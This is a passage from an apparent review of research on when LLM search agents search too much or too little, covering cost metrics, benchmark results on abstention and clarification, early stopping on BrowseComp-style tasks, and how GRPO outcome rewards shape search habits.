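TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number of input tokens, including retrieved passages, and s is the number of searches. The sum covers all questions, including those the model gets wrong. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one.

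Suppose a model receives two questions, "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" Without searching, it answers "Tbilisi" to the first and responds to the second by asking which Georgia the user means. Each response uses 60 generated tokens and 40 input tokens, for a weighted total of 60 + 10 = 70. Both responses are correct, so TPC is 140/2 = 70.

Now suppose the model searches twice on the second question, reads 1,200 input tokens, generates 200 tokens and answers "Tbilisi". That question adds 200 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,500 to the total, and the answer is wrong, so TPC rises to 1,570/1 = 1,570. If the model had made the same searches and then asked for clarification, TPC would have been 1,570/2 = 785. A higher TPC can reflect more searching, more errors, or both.

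TPC can also reflect longer reasoning or longer passages, so it isn't a direct measure of over-search. It doesn't distinguish a harmful wrong answer from an unhelpful one either. It sets L to 0 in the earlier inequality, which makes a careful check look less worthwhile than it would be in a field such as medicine.

The charge of 500 tokens per search appears to be a mistake. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. A charge of 500 would fit a model that costs $10 per million output tokens. At 8,300 tokens per search, the searching model in the Georgia example would have a TPC of about 17,200, not 1,570.

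Across the nine models, average TPC was 381.9 without search and 765.0 with it. For most models, attempts to answer unanswerable questions used more resources than any other outcome. The five models for which Xie and colleagues report passage counts also retrieved 1.8 to 2.5 times as many passages for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

But these passage counts conflict with the TPC figures. At three passages per search, Llama-3.3-70B would have made about 1,780 searches on the whole question set. Searches alone would then account for over 1,200 tokens per correct response, but the reported TPC is 750.5. The counts may come from a different run, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

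### More searches, more reasoning and worse sources

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues varied o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19 searches. Accuracy in this table is the average of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy.

| Maximum searches | Accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Nearly all the improvement came from allowing up to three searches. Raising the limit from 3 to 19 almost doubled the cost and lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points. Between no searches and a limit of 19, answer accuracy rose from 62.5% to about 74%, while abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The best limit therefore depends on what share of users' questions have answers. This test used o4-mini's own search tool instead of the Wikipedia index, so its costs aren't comparable with the average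 costs above.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning makes over-search worse, but their evidence is weak. When they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, abstention accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. Answer accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%. TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, but it includes reasoning tokens, so it would have risen even if the model had searched no more.

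The difference was much larger for o4-mini-deep-research, which is built for long research tasks. It had the highest answer accuracy of the three OpenAI models compared, but its TPC was about 38,900, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. Long research tasks may justify such a high TPC, but short factual questions rarely do.

Xie and colleagues gave six models four sources to search and found that source quality affected cost far more than it affected accuracy. One source was C5, a collection of web pages from which they had removed Wikipedia content.

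| Source | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| C5 | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

TPC was 3.6 times as high with C5 as with the 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and answer accuracy was slightly lower. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase in TPC to additional searches. This is plausible because an agent that finds nothing useful has reason to search again, but longer passages would also raise TPC. Live web search gave the most correct answers and the fewest correct abstentions, perhaps because the web contains something that looks like an answer to almost any question.

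Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect the final response. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same question. When the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to abstain at the end. When they were all unanswerable, its abstention accuracy stayed stable or improved slightly. TPC rose with conversation length in every case, which Xie and colleagues call a snowball effect. But longer conversations also have more input tokens, so TPC would have risen even without additional searches.

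### Why searching discourages abstention

One explanation for the fall in abstention is that documents usually record what people know and seldom mention what nobody knows. To test this, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the retrieved passages as negative if they indicated that the question was flawed or had no answer. They call the other passages positive and describe them as supporting an answer, but because the labelling prompt asked only whether a passage was negative, the positive group must include irrelevant passages as well as misleading ones.

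For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of passages were negative. The six models tested abstained correctly 16% to 20% of the time when every passage was positive and 89% to 99% of the time when every passage was negative. When the passages were mixed, the models abstained more often if most were negative.

The caption mislabels a second set of figures in the same comparison as the percentage of questions in each group. For every model, these figures are about 0, 33, 67 and 100, which add up to 200. Since each search returned three passages, they almost certainly show the average share of negative passages in each group. The number of questions in each group is therefore unknown, and some of the striking percentages could come from small groups.

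The comparison also doesn't prove that negative passages cause abstention. If many writers have described a question as unanswerable, the model can probably recognise that more easily even without the passages. When Xie and colleagues added artificial negative passages to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, though many of these passages may never have reached the models.

### The same search again

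An agent may also search again for something it has just searched for. *CARE-PO* (2026) distinguishes such repeats from calls that return nothing new and relevant. It identifies redundant calls with a judge model that checks whether each call could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring one. In one example from GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, three runs reached the same correct number, but one made extra checking calls over four steps. Whether those checks were wasteful depends on how likely the first result was to be wrong.

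Ning, Long and colleagues looked for repetition outside controlled tests in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026). They analysed 14.44 million requests made to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service for research agents, from June to December 2025. The requests came from 558 anonymised internet addresses in 25 countries. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions by address, time and similarity of meaning. Nearly half of the sessions contained a single query.

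Ning and colleagues then used GPT-5-nano to label a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, which contained about 339,000 pairs of consecutive queries. In 32.15% of the pairs, the second query was identical or nearly identical to the first. Of all the documents returned by either query in these pairs, an average of 78% were returned by both. When the agent moved to a different aspect of the topic, this overlap was only 7%.

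Repetition made up 33.69% of moves in fact-seeking sessions, compared with 22.85% in how-to sessions and 18.19% in sessions that required analysis or comparison. In fact-seeking sessions, it rose to 42.68% by the ninth step. Broader queries accounted for only 9% of moves overall. An agent that can't find a fact therefore often seems to reword its query slightly instead of changing its approach.

DeepResearchGym searches fixed copies of web pages, so repeating an identical query should return the same documents, whereas on the live web it might find something new. But a reworded query can be a sensible attempt to improve poor results, and the logs don't record whether the agent eventually answered correctly. The 32% therefore measures repetition rather than the rate of over-searching.

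The session grouping may also exaggerate repetition. Reinforcement learning typically involves several attempts at the same question, often at the same time and from the same address. Their queries would be close in time and meaning, so the grouping could treat separate attempts as one agent repeating itself. Ning and colleagues removed unusual bursts of repeated queries, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. The logs don't identify the agents, so there is no direct way to check.

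### Searching when the agent should ask

Sometimes the missing information isn't in any document. If a user asks about a director's film from a certain year and the director made two that year, a search can find both but can't show which one the user meant. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which tests whether agents ask for clarification in such cases. Its 211 multi-hop questions, mainly in Chinese, contain 463 ambiguities.

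The researchers started with clear questions and replaced identifying details with descriptions that fit several candidates. In 176 cases, more than one person, place or thing matches the description. Another 125 descriptions contain a factual error, 109 leave out the relevant version or date, and 53 don't specify the criterion, such as how to rank a list. At each step the agent can search, ask or answer. If it asks a suitable question, a simulated user, played by Gemini-3-Flash, provides a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

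Tao and colleagues tested eleven models, first without any hint that the questions might be ambiguous and then with a reminder to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Accuracy without / with reminder | Clarifications requested per question without / with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% / 50.2% | 0.84 / 1.40 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 40.8% / 53.1% | 0.81 / 1.40 |
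| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 39.8% / 38.9% | 0.58 / 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% / 38.9% | 0.64 / 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% / not reported | 0.51 / not reported |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% / 14.6% | 0.07 / 0.42 |

The questions contain 2.2 ambiguities on average, but without a reminder no model averaged even one clarification request per question. Between 79% and 95% of the requests were judged accurate, depending on the model, so the models struggled mainly with deciding to ask rather than with wording the request.

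The reminder helped most models, raising average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten with complete results. Asking more didn't always help, though, as Claude-Opus-4.7 asked nearly twice as often with the reminder but answered two fewer questions correctly. GPT-5.4's score of 27.5% is too low for a fair comparison because a usage-policy filter blocked 37 of its questions. These seem to have been counted as wrong, since 27.5% matches 58 correct answers out of all 211 questions. Without them, its accuracy would be about 33%.

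Tao and colleagues report that agents that kept searching instead of asking the user often did worse than those that guessed. The extra searches may not have caused the errors, because an agent may search longest on the questions it finds hardest. Some searching is also necessary, since the agent may not know that several candidates fit until it sees the results. Once it has found them, though, another search on the same point uses time and money without showing which one the user meant.

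## Answering before enough has been found

An agent can under-search by answering without any search or by stopping its search too soon. Most published rates of under-searching also count errors that no further search would have fixed.

### Claims made without a search

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues measured how often agents made wrong claims in steps where they didn't search. Across the four multi-hop question sets, R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of these steps, and in over 72% of them on questions where it never searched. Search-R1 was wrong in 33.98%, and its smaller 3B version in 42.0%.

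The 72% is the clearest sign of under-search among these figures. R1-Searcher had retrieved nothing for those questions, so its wrong claims came from memory or faulty reasoning. A search could have corrected at least the errors from memory.

Search-R1's rate is harder to interpret, because it rose to 48.70% on questions where the agent searched four times. Wu and colleagues suggest that decisions late in a long transcript are more complex. But a late step without a search often combines earlier findings, so it will be wrong if any of the four searches went badly. Questions that take four searches are also probably harder.

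Zhang and colleagues report under-search rates for more models, using the DAS rule that infers under-search from a wrong final answer. The table shows these rates next to the models' exact-match error rates. Each cell gives results for NQ, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, in that order.

| Model | Under-search rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search | 52.1% / 54.3% / 40.9% | 61.9% / 59.3% / 54.3% |
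| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to search | 50.2% / 52.2% / 36.3% | 56.0% / 57.9% / 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% / 43.1% / 47.3% | 73% / 56% / 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1% / 64.1% / 68.1% | 83% / 64% / 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72.0% / 54.2% / 49.5% | 65% / 61% / 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% / 41.2% / 52.6% | 75% / 53% / 54% |

The under-search rate and the error rate mostly rise and fall together. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on NQ, the under-search rate is higher than the error rate, which would be impossible if both counted wrong answers among all questions.

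Search counts show more directly that Gemini often didn't search. It averaged less than one search per question on every set, so it made none on at least 41% of NQ questions, 60% of HotpotQA questions and 61% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. On the two multi-hop sets, it was wrong more often than GPT-4o, which searched far more. On NQ, however, Gemini was more accurate than GPT-4o with about half as many searches, so skipping a search isn't always a mistake. The commercial models in Kale's study searched more readily, but they still didn't search for 6% to 12.5% of questions about recent changes.

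### Stopping one search short

Qi and colleagues include a HotpotQA transcript in which an agent stops one search too early. The agent is based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and was trained with GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that assigns credit to individual steps. The question is what other name the Earl who ordered the building of Mold Castle was known by, and the reference answer is "Hugh the Fat".

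The agent first searched for almost the whole question at once. According to two of the three passages it retrieved, Robert de Montalt, a Norman, probably built the castle around 1072 on the instructions of Hugh d'Avranches, Earl of Chester. The third mentioned a "Hugh Lupus, Earl of Chester".

The agent correctly identified the Earl as Hugh d'Avranches. It then reasoned that the passages referred to him as the Earl of Chester, treated this title as his other name, and answered "Earl of Chester". It had not yet found a passage about Hugh himself, only something that looked like an answer, and its reasoning did not address whether a title counts as another name.

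A second agent, trained with MetaRAG from the same base model, retrieved the same passages about the castle. It then ran one more search, for other names for Hugh d'Avranches, and found that he was known as Hugh the Fat or Hugh Lupus, which was enough to answer the question.

The first agent also misread its evidence. "Hugh Lupus" was already in the third passage, so a careful reader might have found a correct name without searching again. Exact-match scoring would have marked that name wrong if "Hugh the Fat" was the only accepted answer. Even in this example, which Qi and colleagues chose to illustrate under-search, it is hard to separate the missing search from the reading error.

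In the Vivian Campbell example from the same paper, the model's belief score (its probability of "Yes") was only 0.32 just before the agent guessed his nationality, a sign that it hadn't found enough. Yet the agent wrote that it didn't need to search further because the passages gave the information directly.

### How many errors come from stopping early

To estimate how often this happens, Qi and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, judge the final answers of two agents on all seven question sets. They gave the judge the question, the retrieved passages, the agent's reasoning and answer, and the reference answer. They told it to mark an answer as under-search only if the agent should have searched again before answering, and to exclude cases where the agent misread or misused sufficient evidence.

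The judge found under-search in 35.6% of the GiGPO agent's transcripts and 30.1% of the MetaRAG agent's. The GiGPO agent's average error rate across the seven sets was 60.2%, so by this count roughly six in ten of its errors came from stopping too early. This is a better estimate of under-search than the error rate alone, but the judge didn't run the missing searches, and some may not have helped because the facts weren't in the collection.

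Wu and colleagues compared the number of searches with the number of hops and got a lower estimate. The table shows their results on MuSiQue, with accuracy calculated from their counts.

| Searches compared with hops | R1-Searcher: share of questions / accuracy | Search-R1: share of questions / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 21.8% / 13% | 8.8% / 20% |
| Equal | 67.6% / 32% | 40.0% / 31% |
| More | 10.6% / 17% | 51.2% / 17% |

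Both agents did worse on questions where they made fewer searches than there were hops, but these questions account for only 26% of R1-Searcher's wrong answers and 9% of Search-R1's. For the other wrong answers, the agent made at least as many searches as there were hops, but it may still have searched too little, since an agent can use two searches on the first hop and never reach the second. On Bamboogle, R1-Searcher never made fewer searches than there were hops, yet it got 56% of the questions wrong.

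Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, assessed the evidence instead of the number of searches, using GPT-4.1-mini to label the evidence at each turn in 28,493 transcripts from the same seven question sets. Evidence was good if it was both clear and sufficient. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without search training, answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of transcripts. For four agents trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 35.3%. The opposite error, reaching good evidence but never answering, was much rarer, at 3.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 8.5% for the trained agents.

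The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. Shao and colleagues' cleaning of the question sets probably exaggerates this gap. They removed questions that agents had answered correctly by speculating while a stronger model declined to answer, and those correct answers would have raised the 8.4% figure.

The 31.6% figure also limits how much an agent could gain by searching longer, since more than two-thirds of answers were wrong even when the agent had good evidence. But the definition of "sufficient" refers only to "the query", so some of that evidence may have been sufficient for the agent's latest query but not for the whole question.

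### Harder questions, almost the same number of searches

Zhang and colleagues also broke down HotpotQA results by difficulty, question type and number of supporting facts, for an agent they don't name.

| Questions | Searches per question | Over-search | Under-search | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.32 | 40.2% | 40.2% | 50.0% |
| Medium | 2.67 | 39.4% | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| Hard | 2.60 | 40.2% | 46.9% | 54.7% |
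| Comparison | 2.59 | 73.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| Bridge | 2.58 | 31.9% | 48.1% | 55.6% |
| 2 supporting facts | 2.53 | 42.3% | 39.9% | 48.0% |
| 3 supporting facts | 2.68 | 35.6% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 4 supporting facts | 2.87 | 29.3% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 or more | 2.80 | 10.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Under-search rose from 39.9% on questions with two supporting facts to 70.0% on questions with five or more, but the agent made only 0.27 more searches per question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent stops searching too early on questions that need a lot of information. The nearly constant number of searches fits this explanation. However, HotpotQA's supporting facts are sentences, and several can come from the same article, so a question with five facts doesn't necessarily need five searches.

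The low over-search rate on the questions with the most facts doesn't show that the agent searched efficiently. A search counts as over-search only if the agent could already have given the right answer. When an agent can rarely answer a question, almost none of its searches can count as over-search, even if they repeat earlier queries or look for the wrong person.

Over-search also falls roughly in proportion to accuracy. Dividing the over-search rate by the share of correct answers gives 0.81 for two facts, 0.77 for three and 0.81 for four. If both are shares of questions, the agent over-searched on about the same proportion of the questions it could answer, but it could answer fewer. The ratio drops to 0.33 for five or more facts, but that group may contain only about ten questions.

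Reasoning failures can also raise the under-search rate on these questions. If the agent had the same 72% chance of finding and correctly using each fact, however many the question needed, its accuracy would be 52% with two facts, 37% with three and 27% with four. DAS's under-search rate would therefore rise with the number of facts even if the agent decided when to stop just as well. The measured accuracy fell less steeply, to 46% with three facts and 36% with four.

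Zhang and colleagues found that under-search rose with each step on all three of their question sets, and that on NQ it rose sharply right after the first step. These increases may partly reflect harder questions, because an agent usually answers the easy ones early and the harder ones remain at later steps.

### What ends a long search too soon

Stopping decisions matter more in long research tasks. The questions in BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Models can rarely answer such questions from memory. On *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a successor built around changing knowledge, four Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes all scored about 1% to 5% without tools.

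Agents trained on Wikipedia questions do very little of the searching these tasks require. Qi and colleagues tested four 7B agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. The agents made 2.3 to 3.1 searches per question, retrieved 2.7% to 3.7% of the relevant evidence, and answered 1.5% to 3.5% of the questions correctly. The MetaRAG agent was limited to four turns during training. If the same limit applied in this test, the agents may have had little chance to search longer.

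Much stronger models also stop early when they find something acceptable. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested computer-use agents on shopping tasks that steer them towards worse products. In its hardest version, GPT-5.6-Sol-high failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements, although a better one was further down. In a wider review of 200 purchases, agents often wrote that they had searched enough in both successful and failed attempts, so the statement was a poor guide to whether they had.

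Repeated claims can also make agents stop searching too early. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three agents in controlled collections where several documents repeated the same claim. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs when there was one copy of the claim, but in 20% to 31% when there were eight, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. They weighed the primary evidence well once they had it, so the main problem was stopping before they found it. Deleting that evidence made the agents only 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to abstain from answering.

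A difficult calculation can also end a search. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions from document collections, describes a run that stopped after 13 queries without giving an answer. The paper attributes this to complex reasoning over what the agent had retrieved. The same agent can also search for too long. In another run, it found the correct answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches.

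Some tasks give no clear sign that the search is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) requires exhaustive lists, so an agent that has found eight items has to judge whether a ninth exists. The paper suggests that deciding well when to stop may be the most critical ability for this kind of task.

### Failed searches are often the longest

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, found that most models searched more on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, often coming close to the limit of ten searches. This suggests that early stopping did not cause most of their failures on these hard tasks, since it would tend to make failed attempts shorter than successful ones. One model, A.X-4.0, searched less on the questions it got wrong, which is consistent with premature stopping.

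Other agents run out of searches before they answer. *EvoBrowseComp* attributes DeepSeek-V4's low score on its benchmark to the many attempts that exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls. In an example from *KARL*, GLM 4.5 Air kept trying to verify every detail until it had used all 200 steps, and never answered.

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) labelled failed BrowseComp attempts by the first stage at which the error became unrecoverable. It classed about 78% as exploration failures, meaning the agent hadn't established a reliable search direction. The other categories were tool use, answer synthesis and length limits. None of the four is specifically for early stopping, so the 78% doesn't show how many failures a longer search would have fixed. An agent that commits to the wrong candidate may search for a long time and still miss the answer.

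In tests on the seven shorter question sets, Shao and colleagues found that agents escaped poor evidence fastest when they refined a query or followed up on a finding, and that repeating a query hardly helped.

### When more searching pays

Forcing agents to continue gives more direct evidence. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that models often stopped early on BrowseComp even when allowed many tool calls. Making GLM-4.5 continue just one time more than doubled its tool use and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%, so at least some of its failures came from stopping too soon.

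By the earlier inequality, this gain of 0.08 is worthwhile only if the extra tool calls together cost less than 8% of the value of a right answer, assuming that a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the limit rises to 16%. Such a cost is often worthwhile for long research tasks because finding the answer by hand could take hours.

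Restarting a search can also help. *Glasseek* (2026) gave its agent, Glasseeker-9B, up to 500 turns per attempt on BrowseComp and up to four restarts if it used all its turns without answering. Accuracy rose from 54.5% on the first attempt to 61.6% with restarts. Because any final answer ended the process, the gain came entirely from questions on which the agent had run out of turns. The result shows that some questions took more than 500 turns to answer, but it doesn't measure how often the agent answered too soon.

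Larger models may make better use of extra turns. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), which includes images, found that raising the turn limit improved accuracy substantially, and more for Qwen3-VL-235B than for the 8B version. In *K-BrowseComp*, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 searches raised K-EXAONE-236B-A23B's accuracy by only 4 points and lowered Gemma-4-31B-it's by 1 point.

When returns flatten depends on the task and the agent. Gains on HotpotQA shrank after about three rounds, but *Search More, Think Less* (2026) found useful gains much later on BrowseComp. Its agent, SMTL, scored 48.6% with an average of 151 steps, compared with 41.2% for MiroThinker-v1.0-30B with 206 steps. With a lower limit, SMTL beat MiroThinker in fewer than 69 steps, so more than doubling the number of steps added less than 7.4 points.

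The number of steps can differ from the number of searches because one step can include several tool calls. SMTL averaged 3.5 tool calls per step, so 151 steps would mean about 530 calls if that average held at the higher limit. MiroThinker took more steps but may have made fewer calls.

*W&D* (2026) varied the number of tool calls an agent could make in each turn on BrowseComp. With a limit of 10 turns, more calls per turn consistently improved accuracy, but with a limit of 100, a moderate number worked best. Extra calls therefore helped most when the agent had few turns in which to search.

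Hard questions may need many searches, but Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) found in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* that most rounds of a long search contributed little or nothing to the final result. A controller that helped agents choose their next action cut an average of 14 searches and raised accuracy by an average of 3% on BrowseComp-Plus.

Even when further searching finds the right answer, the agent may not identify it as right. In the tests on forced continuation, GLM-4.5 answered 16% of BrowseComp questions correctly in a single attempt and 67% in at least one of 32 attempts. But a user needs one answer, and it is difficult to choose the right one from many attempts. Another model, K2, found the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts on about 34% of questions, but a majority vote among those attempts was right on only about 12%.

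## How rewards for correct answers shape searching

Most of the trained agents described so far learned to search from an outcome reward, which does not penalize searches (c = 0 in the earlier inequality). Searching therefore increases the expected reward whenever it makes a right answer more likely, even slightly. The training method determines how strongly this incentive pushes an agent to search, and when it stops pushing.

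### How training scores a search

Many of these agents learn through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, give the score, called the advantage, as

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in the group. Training makes the text of rollouts with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely.

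Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question. It searches in four and gets all of them right, then answers from memory in the other four and gets three right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The attempts with a search average +0.38, while those without average (3 × 0.38 − 2.65)/4, or −0.38. Training pushes the model towards searching on this question, even though it was right three times in four without searching.

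If all eight rollouts are right, they all equal the mean and score zero. The four searches were needless, but nothing discourages them.

GRPO also gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same score. In the perfume example, the needless third search for McComb, Mississippi would get the same credit as the two searches that found the answer. A good search in a rollout that ends with a wrong answer would be penalized, which would discourage the model from searching.

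Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push stronger on easy questions. A right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one when half the rollouts are right, and about 3 points more when seven of eight are right. A rare wrong answer from memory on an easy question therefore has a large effect on training, although these are the questions on which the model least needs to search.

The model gets the earlier question right 90% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a search. With four rollouts of each kind, all eight are right in about 53% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The rollouts that search do better in 29% of groups, the rollouts that answer from memory do better in 13%, and both kinds make the same number of errors in the remaining 5%. Over many such questions, the model learns to search more often. With a search cost of 0.08 and no extra harm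 from wrong answers, it should answer from memory, because searching raises its chance of being right by only 0.05.

The drift is also hard to reverse. If the model skips searching in only 1% of its rollouts, every rollout will include a search in about 92% of groups of eight. In those groups, GRPO can't compare searching with not searching, so a model that has become able to answer from memory will rarely learn to do so. This follows from the formula, and the training curves in *SAAS* are consistent with it.

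### What happens during training

*SAAS* tracked a model as it trained with an outcome reward alone. The share of rollouts without a search fell to nearly zero by step 50. Meanwhile, the share of searches made after the model had retrieved enough evidence kept rising and approached one half.

An agent could reach one half by making two searches on every question that needs one. That may be roughly what happened, since the training questions came from HotpotQA and from NQ, where most questions need one hop. After outcome-only training, the agents in *SAAS* made between 1.70 and 2.32 searches per question on NQ, depending on the base model.

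The same paper reports that only 13% to 16% of these agents' searches at test time were redundant, but it measured this with a version of the standalone-query test, which misses searches for evidence that the agent has already found. There is clearer evidence that the agents searched when they didn't need to search at all. After outcome-only training, each of three base models (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory.

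The share of such questions also nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300, from 12.7% to 24.3%, so the search boundary moved during training. If an agent searched on every question throughout, the share of questions with a needless first search would nearly double even though its behaviour had not changed.

*SAAS* attributes the shift to the model's growing capability, but the model may not have learned many new facts. In results that Wang and colleagues reproduce from Search-R1, reinforcement learning without a search engine raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on the seven question sets from 18.1% to 27.1%. Some of that gain probably came from better use of facts the model already had, or from giving answers in the short form that exact match accepts.

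### Before and after training

Zhang and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the figures before and after training. The over-search rates come from the forced-answer test, and the under-search rates are based on wrong final answers.

| Model and question set | Over-search | Under-search | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
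| 7B, NQ | 12.7% / 32.8% | 76.5% / 52.1% | 1.14 / 2.01 | 17.4% / 38.1% |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 17.1% / 30.2% | 71.7% / 54.3% | 1.82 / 2.64 | 19.7% / 40.7% |
| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.2% / 39.2% | 57.9% / 40.9% | 2.34 / 3.20 | 25.3% / 45.7% |
| 14B, NQ | 19.3% / 32.3% | 65.9% / 50.2% | 1.71 / 1.02 | 26.0% / 44.0% |
| 14B, HotpotQA | 22.0% / 29.3% | 62.1% / 52.2% | 2.17 / 1.46 | 29.2% / 42.1% |
| 14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.6% / 32.0% | 54.4% / 36.3% | 2.55 / 2.17 | 34.5% / 56.9% |

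Zhang and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards reduce under-search by making agents search more, which also increases over-search. The 7B results fit this account, but the 14B results don't, because that agent searched less on all three question sets after training and its over-search rate still rose.

Under the forced-answer test, the over-search rate tends to rise with accuracy, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more searching. Training made both models much more accurate, so more of their forced answers were probably right too. Dividing the over-search rate by accuracy roughly corrects for this. The ratio fell in five of the six comparisons and rose only for the 7B model on NQ, from 0.73 to 0.86.

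The 7B agent seems to have become more wasteful. If the rates are shares of searches, which the paper leaves unclear, its needless searches per NQ question rose from about 0.14 before training to 0.66 after. The 14B agent made about 0.33 both before and after training. It made fewer of the searches that the test counts as needed, perhaps because many of them had been badly worded or had returned nothing useful.

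The fall in under-search also mostly reflects a gain in accuracy. On NQ, the 14B agent's under-search rate fell by about 16 percentage points while it made 0.7 fewer searches per question, so extra searching can't explain the improvement. The agent must have written better queries, read the passages better or put its answers in a form that exact match accepts.

### The same reward can produce different habits

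An outcome reward doesn't by itself determine how much an agent searches, and agents trained with the same reward can be equally accurate while searching at different rates. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an outcome reward several times and changed only the batch size, which controls how much data the model collects before updating. The agents trained with batches of 64 and 128 both averaged 44.9% accuracy over five question sets, but one made 2.98 searches per question and the other made 2.02.

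Across the five batch sizes, the agents averaged 2.11, 2.98, 2.02, 2.88 and 2.99 searches per question. Averages so close to whole numbers suggest that each agent habitually made the same number of searches, either two or three, on almost any question, though averages can't prove this. Both habits earn the same reward if they lead to the same number of right answers.

Differences between training recipes can be even larger. *SAAS* reports that Search-R1 made 1.25 searches per question, while the paper's own outcome-trained agent made 2.94 from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model. The second agent was also more accurate, at 50.2% against 42.9%, so some of its extra searches may have helped. The recipes differed in other ways too. For example, Search-R1 rewards only exact matches, whereas the *SAAS* run gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the reference.

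An outcome reward can discourage searching. GRPO reinforces rollouts that score above their group's average, so if the rollouts that search score lower than the others, training makes the model search less.

In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents in which a leader assigns search tasks, searchers carry them out and report back, and an answerer writes the final answer. They point out that an outcome reward would give every searcher in a run the same score, whether or not the leader passes on that searcher's report. A searcher that finds the right passage can therefore go unrewarded because the rest of the team fails to use it.

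### Why agents still answer too early

Outcome rewards do not eliminate under-search, even though searching carries no penalty during training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with exact match as the reward and found deficient searching in 23.36% of its transcripts across the seven question sets. They counted a transcript as deficient if the agent never searched, repeated a query, or issued a malformed or meaningless query.

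That figure mixes under-search with over-search, because a repeated query is usually needless. It also includes any questions the agent answered correctly from memory. The agent answered correctly in 19.8% of the deficient transcripts, compared with 52.0% of the rest. Hard questions may account for part of this gap, since an agent that can't find an answer has more reason to repeat a query. In two-thirds of the transcripts where the agent failed to retrieve the answer, its searching showed none of these faults, and its queries were valid and distinct.

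Rewarding lucky guesses is one likely cause of under-searching. Suppose the model attempts a hard question eight times. Seven attempts search sensibly but end with a wrong answer, and one guesses correctly without searching. The guess scores +2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38. This trains the model to guess on hard questions that it should research.

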